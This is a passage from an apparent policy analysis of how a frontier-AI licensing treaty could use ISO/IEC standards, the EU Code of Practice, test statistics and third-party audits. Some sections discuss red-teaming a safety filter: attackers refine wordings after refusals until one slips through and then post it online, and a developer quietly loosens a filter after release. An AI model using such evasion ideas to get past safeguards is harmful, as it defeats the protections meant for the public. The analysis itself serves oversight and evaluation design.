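| Risk tiers | Tiers for those four must be measurable and based on capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached | How many tiers there are and where each begins |
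| Estimates | Probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers or words such as "moderate" |
| Acceptability | A written justification and a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable and how wide the margin is |
| Release | No release unless the developer has found the risks acceptable | The finding itself |

The chapter's most concrete threshold concerns the theft of models. Developers must protect their models against, among others, outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code has no equally specific description of the amateur whom a model must not help to make a virus. METR has published a template with sample wording for unacceptable tiers, but the Code does not prescribe it and developers can change it.

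The Code sets no fixed values, but it requires more than the ISO/IEC standards do. It names catastrophic risks and requires developers to estimate risk as well as test capabilities. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts this with the usual practice of only comparing test results with capability thresholds. Developers must also send their frameworks, unredacted, to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The Code lets developers rely on international standards to the extent they cover its provisions, so ISO/IEC 42001 might help assign responsibilities but could not provide the tiers.

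According to CSET, the main protection is that developers must decide in advance how much risk to accept, so they cannot conveniently adjust their tolerance when a release decision approaches. This is a little optimistic, because the Code also requires developers to update their frameworks as appropriate, and a developer could use an update to loosen a tier before a launch. It would, however, have to record how and why it made the change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Larkfield could loosen its criteria without telling anyone outside the company.

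Larkfield would find the Code harder to satisfy. It would have to include biological weapons in its assessment, and it could not define a risk tier by comparison with rival models, because tiers must be based on what the model can do. Before putting the model on the market, it would have to report to the AI Office why it considered the risk acceptable and what its filter's limitations were. But it could set its highest tier at designing an entirely new pathogen, which its model cannot yet do, and argue that a filter is sufficient for anything less. The AI Office could challenge that argument as inadequate, but could not point to a tier in the Code that Larkfield's model had crossed.

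A treaty could copy most of what the Code specifies, including the list of risks and the rule against proceeding when those risks are unacceptable. The parties would still have to agree on where the biological tier begins and how often a filter may fail.

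## Evaluation methods and the evidence they can give

Suppose the parties to the treaty agree that a model may not give an untrained person substantial help with a dangerous virus, and that a filter may let such a request through at most once in 10,000 attempts. Larkfield's laboratory reports that its new model is within both limits, but the licensing authority's laboratory reports that it is not. The laboratories can disagree without either having made a mistake, because the treaty set the limits but not how to measure them.

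### What two laboratories would have to agree on

A test method must specify at least six things before two laboratories can expect to get the same result. The table shows what the two laboratories might have chosen for each.

| Element | Larkfield's laboratory | The authority's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 40 multiple-choice questions on virology | 40 practical problems, such as finding the error in a laboratory procedure |
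| Tools and effort used to draw out ability | No tools, one attempt per question | Web search, ten attempts per problem |
| Human baseline | Trained virologists | Untrained volunteers |
| Scoring | Automatic marking against an answer key | Two experts judge each answer |
| Sample size for the filter | 300 attempts to get past it | 30,000 attempts |
| Pass mark | The model scores below the virologists | The model adds less than ten points to the volunteers' score |

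The difference in effort alone could reverse the verdict. If the model solves a typical problem on one attempt in five, a laboratory that allows a single attempt will record a score of about 20%. A laboratory that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The ten-attempt test may be more realistic, since someone trying to make a virus can also make repeated attempts. Ziosi and colleagues point out that laboratories may test a model with less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will have after release. Small differences in prompt wording can also change the results.

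The same model can get different scores on a multiple-choice test depending on whether the laboratory uses the probability the model assigns to each answer or the text it writes, as Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI*. Their framework therefore specifies the scoring mode, the exact version of the test data and the settings that control randomness in the model's output, and it includes a confidence interval with every score. It also fixes some cut-offs in advance. For example, a system that takes unsafe actions in 20% or more of cases gets the lowest safety rating, however well it does otherwise. A published method can therefore set numerical limits, although Raza and colleagues have yet to validate theirs in actual deployments, and a 20% limit would be far too loose for help with viruses.

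Forty tasks are too few to apply the authority's pass mark reliably. A score of 50% on 40 tasks has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, which could hide the ten-point difference the authority wants to detect. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about five points.

Both laboratories' methods could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, because clause 9.1 leaves the choice of methods to the organisation. Larkfield must keep evidence of its results, so an authority with access to the records could discover that Larkfield had allowed only one attempt, but no clause requires ten. Raza and colleagues observe that 42001, 23894 and similar frameworks typically do not prescribe common metrics for different kinds of AI. That is reasonable in a standard for every organisation that uses AI, since a bank's credit model and Larkfield's chatbot have few useful measurements in common.

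### The ISO/IEC testing documents

SC 42 has published or started several documents on testing.

| Document | Status | Subject | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Published 2022 | Performance of systems that sort items into categories | Not covered |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published 2021 | Overview of robustness in neural networks | Not covered |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | Mathematical proofs of robustness | Not covered |
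| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published 2025 | Software testing applied to AI | No specific method |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Late draft in June 2026 | Verification and validation | No specific method |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Published July 2026 | Benchmarks graded by complexity and use | None named in its scope |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Early stage | Red teaming | None named in its scope |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Early stage | Quality and safety of generative AI that answers in text | Misuse in general, but no specific danger |

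TS 4213 is more useful to Larkfield's case than its subject suggests, because a filter is a classifier that sorts conversations into those it blocks and those it allows. The specification gives standard ways to count a classifier's misses and false alarms, and the authority's choice of count matters a great deal. Suppose a filter screens 100,000 conversations, 50 of them dangerous, and it misses one of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 500 harmless ones. Its accuracy, the share of conversations it sorts correctly, is 99.5%. A filter that blocked nothing would score 99.95% while missing all 50 dangerous conversations. An authority would therefore need to set its limit on missed dangerous conversations rather than on accuracy. TS 4213 could define that measure, but the authority would have to choose the limit itself.

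The 24029 series deals with whether a neural network's output stays stable when its input changes slightly, as when someone adds noise to a photograph. Part 2 covers formal methods, which can prove that no change within a given range will alter the output. Such a proof would be ideal for licensing because it applies to every input in the range, including those an attacker would pick. But NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a new testing standard notes that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable. A small change to a sentence is also hard to define, since one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. SC 42 has been working on a third part, about statistical methods.

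The 42119 series is closer to frontier AI, but its more advanced parts are general. Part 7, on red teaming, has been a registered project since April 2025. ISO/IEC describe its planned scope as "technology-agnostic guidance" on identifying risks and attack routes and on planning and carrying out an assessment. A laboratory could use such guidance to test whether a model gives help with viruses, but only if it had already decided to look for that. TR 42106 (ISO/IEC, 2026) is a Technical Report and contains no requirements. According to a draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the report's aim was to examine whether benchmarks graded in this way are feasible.

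### The proposed standard for generative AI

Part 8 of the series is the best candidate for a licensing test. Singapore proposed it, and IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that SC 42 considered it in April at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, the entry from the German standards body DIN, dates the project from 12 September 2025 and lists it under a working group that SC 42 shares with the committee on software engineering. ISO lists it as an approved work item with a draft prepared by the working group.

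BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* argues for the specification on the grounds that laboratories now test generative AI inconsistently and that industry, including model developers, wants a common approach. The specification would cover two main methods. In benchmarking, a laboratory gives the model a prepared set of tasks and compares its answers with criteria fixed beforehand. In red teaming, people or other models invent prompts as they go, looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse the system. For Larkfield's application, a benchmark can measure the model's knowledge of virology, and a red team can test whether the filter withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it.

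Singapore wants different organisations and countries to get reproducible and comparable results. The proposal would only partly achieve this, because the specification it describes is qualitative. It sets out what an assessment should cover but omits quantitative details such as the "minimum number of prompts". One laboratory could therefore send 100 prompts and another 10,000, and both could conform. Both would still have to consider the same concerns, and the planned guidance on documentation could help an authority see why their results differed.

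It is also unclear whether the proposal covers dangerous capabilities. The risks BSI lists are invented facts, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. The description of red teaming mentions the "potential for misuse", which could include weapons, but nothing in the proposal requires a laboratory to test for them. The proposal excludes attacks other than prompts, so a laboratory would not check whether someone had corrupted the training data.

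The restriction to text may be more serious. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, one of the more convincing capability tests so far, measured what a model could do over many steps. A specification for systems that turn text into text would probably not cover such a test. Singapore itself has treated agents separately. In October it released a starter kit for testing them, which covers the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*).

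### What a clean result supports

The missing number of prompts is an important omission, because the number determines how much a clean result can show.

Suppose Larkfield replaces the filter that failed once in fifty attempts with a better one, and testers try 300 times to get past it without success. If the filter fails with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 attempts, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A filter with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

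Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 shows that n attempts without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is below the treaty's limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 attempts without a failure, a hundred times as many attempts as Larkfield's laboratory made. If one attempt results in a failure, the laboratory needs about 47,000 attempts to support the same claim.

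At five minutes each, a person would need 2,500 hours to read 30,000 answers from those attempts. Software can mark them faster, but it makes its own mistakes. If it misses one real failure in ten, 30,000 apparently clean results support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 9,000.

The test can also reject good filters. A filter with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 attempts without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 585,000. A standards committee could make the test fairer by using a larger sample and allowing a few failures, but the testing would cost more.

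The method also has to fix the number of attempts beforehand and require the developer to report every test it ran. Otherwise, the developer could repeat the test and send the authority only a clean result. A filter with a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of passing the 300-attempt test each time, so a developer that ran the test 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean result.

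### Attackers who learn from failure

All these figures are valid only if the attempts are independent and resemble what the filter will face after release. Neither condition holds when people deliberately try to misuse the system.

Results from the same laboratory can fail to be independent of each other. Suppose the testers' 300 attempts consist of 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and a filter that recognises an idea recognises every rewording of it. The laboratory then has ten independent results rather than 300. If none of the ten is a failure, the laboratory can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

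Attackers after release are an even bigger problem, because each refusal gives them a hint about what to try next. Suppose that one wording in 100,000 gets past Larkfield's filter. A laboratory making 30,000 random attempts has a 74% chance of never finding it. But a patient attacker may find it, and it will then work almost every time. If he posts it online, it will work for everyone who reads the post. The filter will still fail on only 1 in 100,000 random prompts, but it will fail close to 100% of the time for the people the treaty is meant to guard against, and a larger random sample would not fix this.

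The effort needed to defeat a safeguard is a better measure against such people than performance on a random sample of prompts, which is not relevant to misuse. The American certification company UL rates some safes by how long they resist skilled attackers with specified tools, and a safe rated TL-30 has lasted 30 minutes. Larkfield's equivalent might be that five experienced testers, each working for 200 hours, found no reliable way past the filter. The EU Code of Practice already describes people who might steal a model by their number, time and budget. An effort rating does not give a probability of disaster, and testers' skill is harder to standardise than a drill. A newly published technique could also make the rating invalid overnight.

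### Three kinds of open problem

A standards committee could put right more or less of this depending on why each problem remains unsolved. In their April 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems of frontier risk management into three kinds: those that lack scientific or technical consensus, those where frontier AI does not fit established risk management, and failures of implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it. Of the 11 problems listed under risk analysis, five are of the first kind, four of the second and two of the third. These counts are only a rough guide, since Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few listed problems because researchers have hardly explored it.

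There is no consensus on several problems, including how to keep capability tests valid and reproducible as models improve and how to predict real-world outcomes from test results. Realistic tests are slow and expensive, and those in areas such as biology can themselves create security risks. Trials with a representative number of human participants are rare. Choosing a method by committee vote would not make the test valid.

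Ziosi and colleagues describe early attempts to bridge the gap between capability and risk, which is part of the poor fit with established risk management. Researchers choose an attack scenario, break it into steps, and estimate how much AI changes the attacker's chance of success at each step. If making a virus takes four steps and an amateur has a 10% chance at each, his overall chance is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. Raising each chance to 30% with a model's help makes the overall chance 81 in 10,000, and raising each to 20% makes it 16 in 10,000. An error of ten percentage points at each step therefore changes the final estimate about fivefold. The method also needs an estimate of how many people will try.

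Such a model at least makes the uncertain numbers visible, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision. The same applies to popular measures of general ability, such as METR's estimates of the length of task an AI model can complete half the time.

A treaty could help most with two problems of implementation: securing genuinely independent outside assessors, and getting developers to monitor their models thoroughly after release, which is largely voluntary. A licence condition could supply the incentive to solve these problems, which are not mainly due to gaps in the science.

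### NIST's draft and the industry's reply

NIST has been trying to speed up standards writing by preparing what it calls zero drafts. It consults widely, writes as complete a text as it can, and offers it to the American committee that takes part in SC 42. AI testing was one of the first two topics.

NIST's outline defines testing as one form of evaluation, and a test as a strictly specified, repeatable procedure for determining a measurable characteristic. Larkfield's 40 questions would count as a test, but an improvised red-team exercise might not. NIST also warns that some characteristics cannot be evaluated as rigorously as high-assurance work requires, that results hold only for a limited time, and that many findings will be probabilistic.

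But NIST chose not to prescribe methods, because "the field is developing too rapidly" to standardise them. At the end of July 2026, it still had only an outline on testing, although its companion draft on documentation had reached a full public version. In August it released a separate framework to help organisations design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This approach is sensible for a hospital choosing software, but in a licensing system it would let applicants design the tests used to assess them.

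In its comments on the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, asked for separate, more specific guidance for advanced models. It argued that testers know what to look for in a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, but cannot list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The guidance would extend the existing ISO/IEC standards and go to SC 42 with the rest of the draft. For biological risks, the Forum wanted testers to consult virologists and other scientists with laboratory experience.

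Two of the Forum's other comments apply to Larkfield. The Forum asked NIST to distinguish a model from the finished system, which usually has extra safeguards. Larkfield's model should get different results with and without its filter, and an authority would want both sets in case someone steals the model. The Forum also asked whether the standard would cover testing for conformity assessment, which aims to show an outsider that a product meets stated requirements. Most of NIST's outline seemed to be about testing during development. A developer looking for weaknesses can change its method every day, but an authority comparing applicants needs to use the same method for all of them.

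The Forum's members want international standards for testing advanced models, which is significant because they would be applying for licences themselves. They also have an interest in some of the details. The Forum recommended that evaluators often measure marginal risk against other available tools, a comparison of the kind Larkfield used to justify its release. A licensing standard could call for that figure, but the figure should not replace a fixed baseline, for the reasons the Forum gave when it warned of risk creep.

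### Whether it is too early to standardise

NIST's caution is a serious argument against fixing test methods now. If experts can't agree on a valid method, approval by ISO and IEC won't make one valid. A standard can also keep a bad test in use long after researchers have found the flaw. Developers may train their models to do well on the test, so that scores improve faster than safety does. The public may also think a model that passes an official test is safer than an untested one, even if the test is weak evidence of safety.

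However, a licensing authority can wait for the science to mature only if it stops issuing licences. Each time it grants or refuses one, it relies on some evaluation method, and if the treaty doesn't specify that method, an official or the applicant will choose it. With a common test, even a mediocre one, the authority at least treats applicants alike, and outsiders can find the test's faults.

Some of the six elements of a test method are more mature than others. Good task sets and ways of drawing out a model's ability change quickly, but the arithmetic of sample size is stable, as is the need to record the model's version, count the attempts, report retakes and state the human baseline. SC 42 could require all of these today. A technical body could then choose the tasks and the level of effort for each round of licensing, and the treaty could make its choice binding until the next round.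 The immaturity of the methods is therefore a good reason to keep particular tasks out of an ISO standard, but it does not justify licensing models without an agreed test.

Governments have made some progress towards agreement. A network of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on evaluation practice in July (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The institutes were still discussing how to evaluate agents. China takes part in SC 42 but is not listed as a member of the network, so a treaty that included China could not simply adopt the network as its technical body.

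### A test that nobody outside can read

The White House has tried another way of coping with immature methods, choosing some and keeping them secret. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House disclosed neither the testing metrics nor the start date when it announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was finished. Officials previewed the framework for selected technology companies, but most smaller and open-source developers were not among them (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

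The companies that saw the preview can at least begin to prepare, but a developer outside that group doesn't know which tasks officials will set, how many attempts they will allow or what score is too high. It may therefore spend money on the wrong safeguards or hold back a model that would have passed. If officials object to its model, it can't ask another laboratory to repeat the test and show that the officials made an error.

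In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the White House AI framework to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Their appeal, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them and give them undue influence over the regulator, and that Congress needs to see the framework to legislate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* draws a comparison with banking, where outside auditors have to understand how the rules define a violation.

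The legal group Protect Democracy had already sued on 1 September for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The government later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

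Some secrecy is justified, and the coalition accepts in its letter that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework. If Larkfield had the authority's 40 problems in advance, it could train its model to fail them, and problems about dangerous viruses might be hazardous to publish. But an authority can keep its questions secret and still publish the number of questions, the tools and attempts it allows, the human baseline, the scoring rules, the pass mark and a set of harmless practice questions.

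Under a treaty, a national authority might be too lenient with its own country's developers, so other governments' laboratories would need to see even the secret test questions, in confidence, and repeat a sample of the tests.

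## What a certificate proves

An authority with too few laboratories of its own might accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that a developer is fit for a licence, because an outside auditor has already examined the developer at the developer's expense. How much the authority can infer from the certificate depends on what the auditor examined and who checks the auditor.

### Accreditation and the certifier's independence

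If Larkfield wants a certificate, it hires a certification body to audit its management system. An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, separately assesses whether the certification body is competent and impartial. Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025 to add rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist India's accreditation body uses to assess certification bodies, reproduces most of both standards.

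To stay independent, a certifier may not advise its 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out their internal audits. A consultant who helped Larkfield build its system should normally wait two years before auditing it. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must be different from those who did the audit.

ISO/IEC 42006 also sets qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training that includes AI management system audits. The team must collectively understand machine learning and the risk management process in ISO/IEC 23894. No clause requires the team to include a biologist or anyone who has tried to break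 a model's safeguards. The certifier must decide what knowledge each client calls for, so it could bring in a virologist for Larkfield, but only to advise the auditors.

Larkfield pays for all of this and chooses its certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to show that financial pressure does not compromise their impartiality, but a certifier that often refuses certificates may still lose business to one that rarely does.

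*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much this can matter. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These changes made auditors 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

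A licensing authority could copy the reform by assigning certifiers itself and paying them out of licence fees, but repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether Larkfield's risk criteria are clear enough, so an overly generous verdict would be hard to expose.

### Two stages, then yearly visits

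The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment. LRQA, a certification company, tells customers in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* that this visit usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the system works in practice and whether the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity before granting the certificate. For a minor one, a satisfactory plan to correct it is enough.

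A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system, and does a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. Between visits, the client must report anything that might affect its ability to keep meeting the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new sites and major changes to processes, but not new models. If Larkfield trained a far more capable model in February under unchanged procedures, its certifier might not hear of it until the autumn.

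The client also knows when the auditors are coming, because the certifier must agree the dates in advance. Advance notice is sensible with a cooperative client, since auditors need the right people to be in the office. The client may also object to particular auditors, and a guide normally accompanies each one. ISO/IEC 17021-1 provides for short-notice or unannounced visits to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up on suspended clients, but not as a routine practice.

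### What auditors see and what they leave untested

Auditors gather evidence by interviewing staff, observing processes and reading records. At Larkfield they would read the impact assessment that lists biological weapons, check that the product director had accepted the residual risk, and look at what the company did after learning that its filter failed once in fifty attempts. They would not have to try to get past the filter themselves. None of the clauses that NABCB reproduces requires an auditor to test a model.

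The auditors cannot read everything, so they take a sample, and they must warn the client that this leaves some uncertainty. Suppose Larkfield has 400 records of release decisions, most of them for small updates, and the auditors pick 20 at random. If a quarter of the records break Larkfield's own rules, the auditors are almost certain to find at least one. If ten records do, the chance falls to about 40%. If only one does, the chance is 5%, even though that record might be for the model that helps people make a virus.

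ISO/IEC 42006 calls for a "risk-based selection" of evidence, so good auditors would not pick files at random and would probably ask for the one on the most capable model. Still, an audit of this kind is much better at finding habitual carelessness than at finding a single terrible decision.

A client may also tell the certifier beforehand that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the system adequately without that material, and refuse to proceed if it can't. Larkfield's most sensitive files might well be those that describe how its model helps with viruses. A certifier that agreed to do without them could still confirm that Larkfield had a process for assessing biological risk, but it would learn little about how well the process had worked where it mattered most.

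The licensing authority may never learn what the auditors find. If the auditors see signs of an immediate and significant risk, the team leader must tell the client and, if possible, the certification body, which may then change the audit plan or end the audit. The certification body must keep information about the client confidential unless the client consents in writing or the law requires disclosure. A treaty could create such a legal requirement. Without one, an auditor alarmed by Larkfield's test results normally could not report them to anyone outside Larkfield and the certification body.

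Certifiers make modest claims about their certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. EY CertifyPoint (2026) goes further in a certificate issued to Google under the quality management standard ISO 9001, warning that because certifiers rely on samples, the certificate gives no assurance about how well the company performs. The wording is defensive and concerns a different standard, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs both kinds of audit. It would be odd for a licensing authority to rely on an assurance that certifiers were unwilling to give.

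### The certificates of frontier developers

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it was one of the first frontier developers to obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman, a certification body accredited by ANAB, issued the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also lists the certificate, in an entry created or renewed in October 2025. Other large AI companies have made similar announcements, some disclosing more than others.

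| Company | Date | Certifier and accreditor | Scope as the company describes it | Training of new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | November 2024 | Schellman, ANAB | Four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Not mentioned |
| Google | December 2024 | Not stated | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman, ANAB | "Our AI management system" | Unclear |
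| Microsoft | By March 2025 | Mastermind, International Accreditation Service | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Business Chat | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Consumer and business AI products and models, as AI producer and provider | Probably included for models in products |

Only OpenAI's description mentions models. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the management system covers them in the company's role as an AI "producer". ISO and IEC use this term both for organisations that develop AI products or services and for those that test and deploy them. On that reading, the scope should include training a model meant for ChatGPT, but it is less clear whether it includes a model that OpenAI keeps for internal research. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which lists the audited standards that apply to each product, has no column for 42001, and OpenAI's *Trust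 Portal* does not list 42001 among the company's ISO certifications. Both pages are mainly for customers worried about data security, so the omission may mean nothing, but an authority would want to see the certificate itself.

Anthropic's announcement refers to policies for designing and developing AI systems, which suggests that the certificate covers at least some development. Anthropic's support site lists the certificate in an article about its commercial products. Neither description shows whether the auditors looked at training runs.

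The other three companies describe the scope of their certification by product. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. AWS names Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to models from several developers, including Anthropic. An audit of Bedrock is very unlikely to show how Anthropic trained Claude.

ISO/IEC 42006 makes it harder for a client to choose a convenient scope. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system", and that the client's risk assessment deals with links to activities outside the scope. Training Gemini looks like a significant process for the Gemini app. But ISO published 42006 in July 2025, after certifiers had issued at least four of these five certificates.

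An authority could clear up much of this by writing to the certifier. Certifiers must normally disclose a client's certified scope to anyone who asks, and each certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. ServiceNow, a business software company, publishes this information for its own certificate. The scope covers AI features that use both its own models and other companies', under a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025. A treaty could require every applicant to publish the same information and to include training in the certified scope.

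### What the criterion would discriminate

If the leading developers already hold certificates, requiring one would rarely decide whether a developer gets a licence. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones are certified. Learning that Larkfield has a certificate raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to about 51%, and learning that it has none lowers the chance to 33%. A missing certificate would therefore be more informative, but only until the treaty made certificates compulsory and the careless developers without one got them.

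The certificate also does not distinguish developers by how dangerous their work is. Intercom, which sells customer service software, announced in *Building trust through responsible AI* that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the same standard to which Anthropic is certified. SC 42 intended this, since it wrote the standard for organisations of every size and type. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, which was good news for customers, but they could not use the result to compare the models on Bedrock.

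A defender of certification could accept all this and still want the requirement, because a certificate that every developer holds could make them all safer even though it wouldn't distinguish between them. Almost everyone who applies for a driving licence eventually passes the test, but the test is still useful if preparing for it makes people drive better. There is a fair amount of evidence from older standards on whether certification has a similar effect.

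### Evidence from pollution and quality management

ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of 42001, requires a management system and lets each organisation set its own environmental objectives. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared certified and uncertified plants among more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. They call ISO 14001's enforcement a "weak sword" because it relies on outside audits without requiring firms to publish the results. Certified plants nevertheless reduced their emissions more than the others. The result held when Potoski and Prakash allowed for each plant's record of emissions and compliance, and for the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to seek certification.

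This is good evidence that an undemanding standard with private audits can change behaviour. But every plant studied was also subject to pollution law, with a regulator that could penalise violations, so the study cannot show what certification achieves without such a law. If the study applies to frontier AI at all, it supports using 42001 alongside binding limits.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching adopters of ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not adopted it. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business afterwards, and the survivors grew faster in sales and employment. Injury rates at the adopters declined slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is mainly about giving customers what they ordered, so it would be unfair to fault the standard for this. But the finding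 suggests that a management system helps most with the aims its owner already has. Larkfield wants to sell its model, and a certified system might help it do so more efficiently.

An average can also hide large differences between certified firms. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Aravind and Christmann examined how thoroughly facilities with ISO 14001 certificates had put the standard into practice. Some followed it in their daily work, while others did much less once they had the certificate. Certified facilities that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly.

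For a licensing authority, the last study is the most troubling. A government deciding whether to encourage certification across an industry cares about the average effect of a certificate, and both Potoski and Prakash's result and the 20% fall in injuries that Viswanathan and colleagues found are encouraging. But an authority considering Larkfield's application needs to know which kind of certificate holder Larkfield is. It could learn more from the audit reports than from the certificate, because auditors have to record nonconformities and their evidence for them. A treaty that made certification a condition should therefore require applicants to hand over the reports.

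### The PIP breast implants

A company can also have strict criteria and dishonestly ignore them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants around the world that it had filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its documents. EU law required an outside body to approve and monitor its quality system. PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the certifier. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

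A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the certifier would have discovered the fraud by checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown how little approved silicone the company was buying. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or check the manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court also held that certification was meant to protect patients, and left it to national law to decide when a certifier was liable to them. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

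The EU had already begun to change the rules. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years. The Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in 2017, makes them compulsory at least once every five years. During these visits, auditors must generally also test a sample of the devices, or of material from production, to check that it matches the manufacturer's documents. A surprise visit alone might not have been enough at PIP, since industrial and medical silicone look much the same in a barrel.

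A frontier developer could deceive a 42001 auditor in a similar way. Larkfield might show the auditor test results for a model with a strict filter, then loosen the filter after release because customers complained. If Larkfield did not record the change, the paperwork would not reveal it. An unannounced inspector might well notice it by repeating a few dozen of Larkfield's own tests on the model that customers use. This check would not need an agreed capability threshold, because the inspector would only be comparing the product with its file. However, it would not catch a developer that truthfully recorded that its model was dangerous and released it anyway.

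### Embedded evaluators and new audit duties

In 2026, developers and governments in the United States began trying forms of oversight that give outsiders closer access to models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

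Because these evaluators are present all year, they are more likely than a certification auditor to hear that engineers have loosened a filter. They can also publish what they find, while a certifier delivers its report to the client and is bound by confidentiality.

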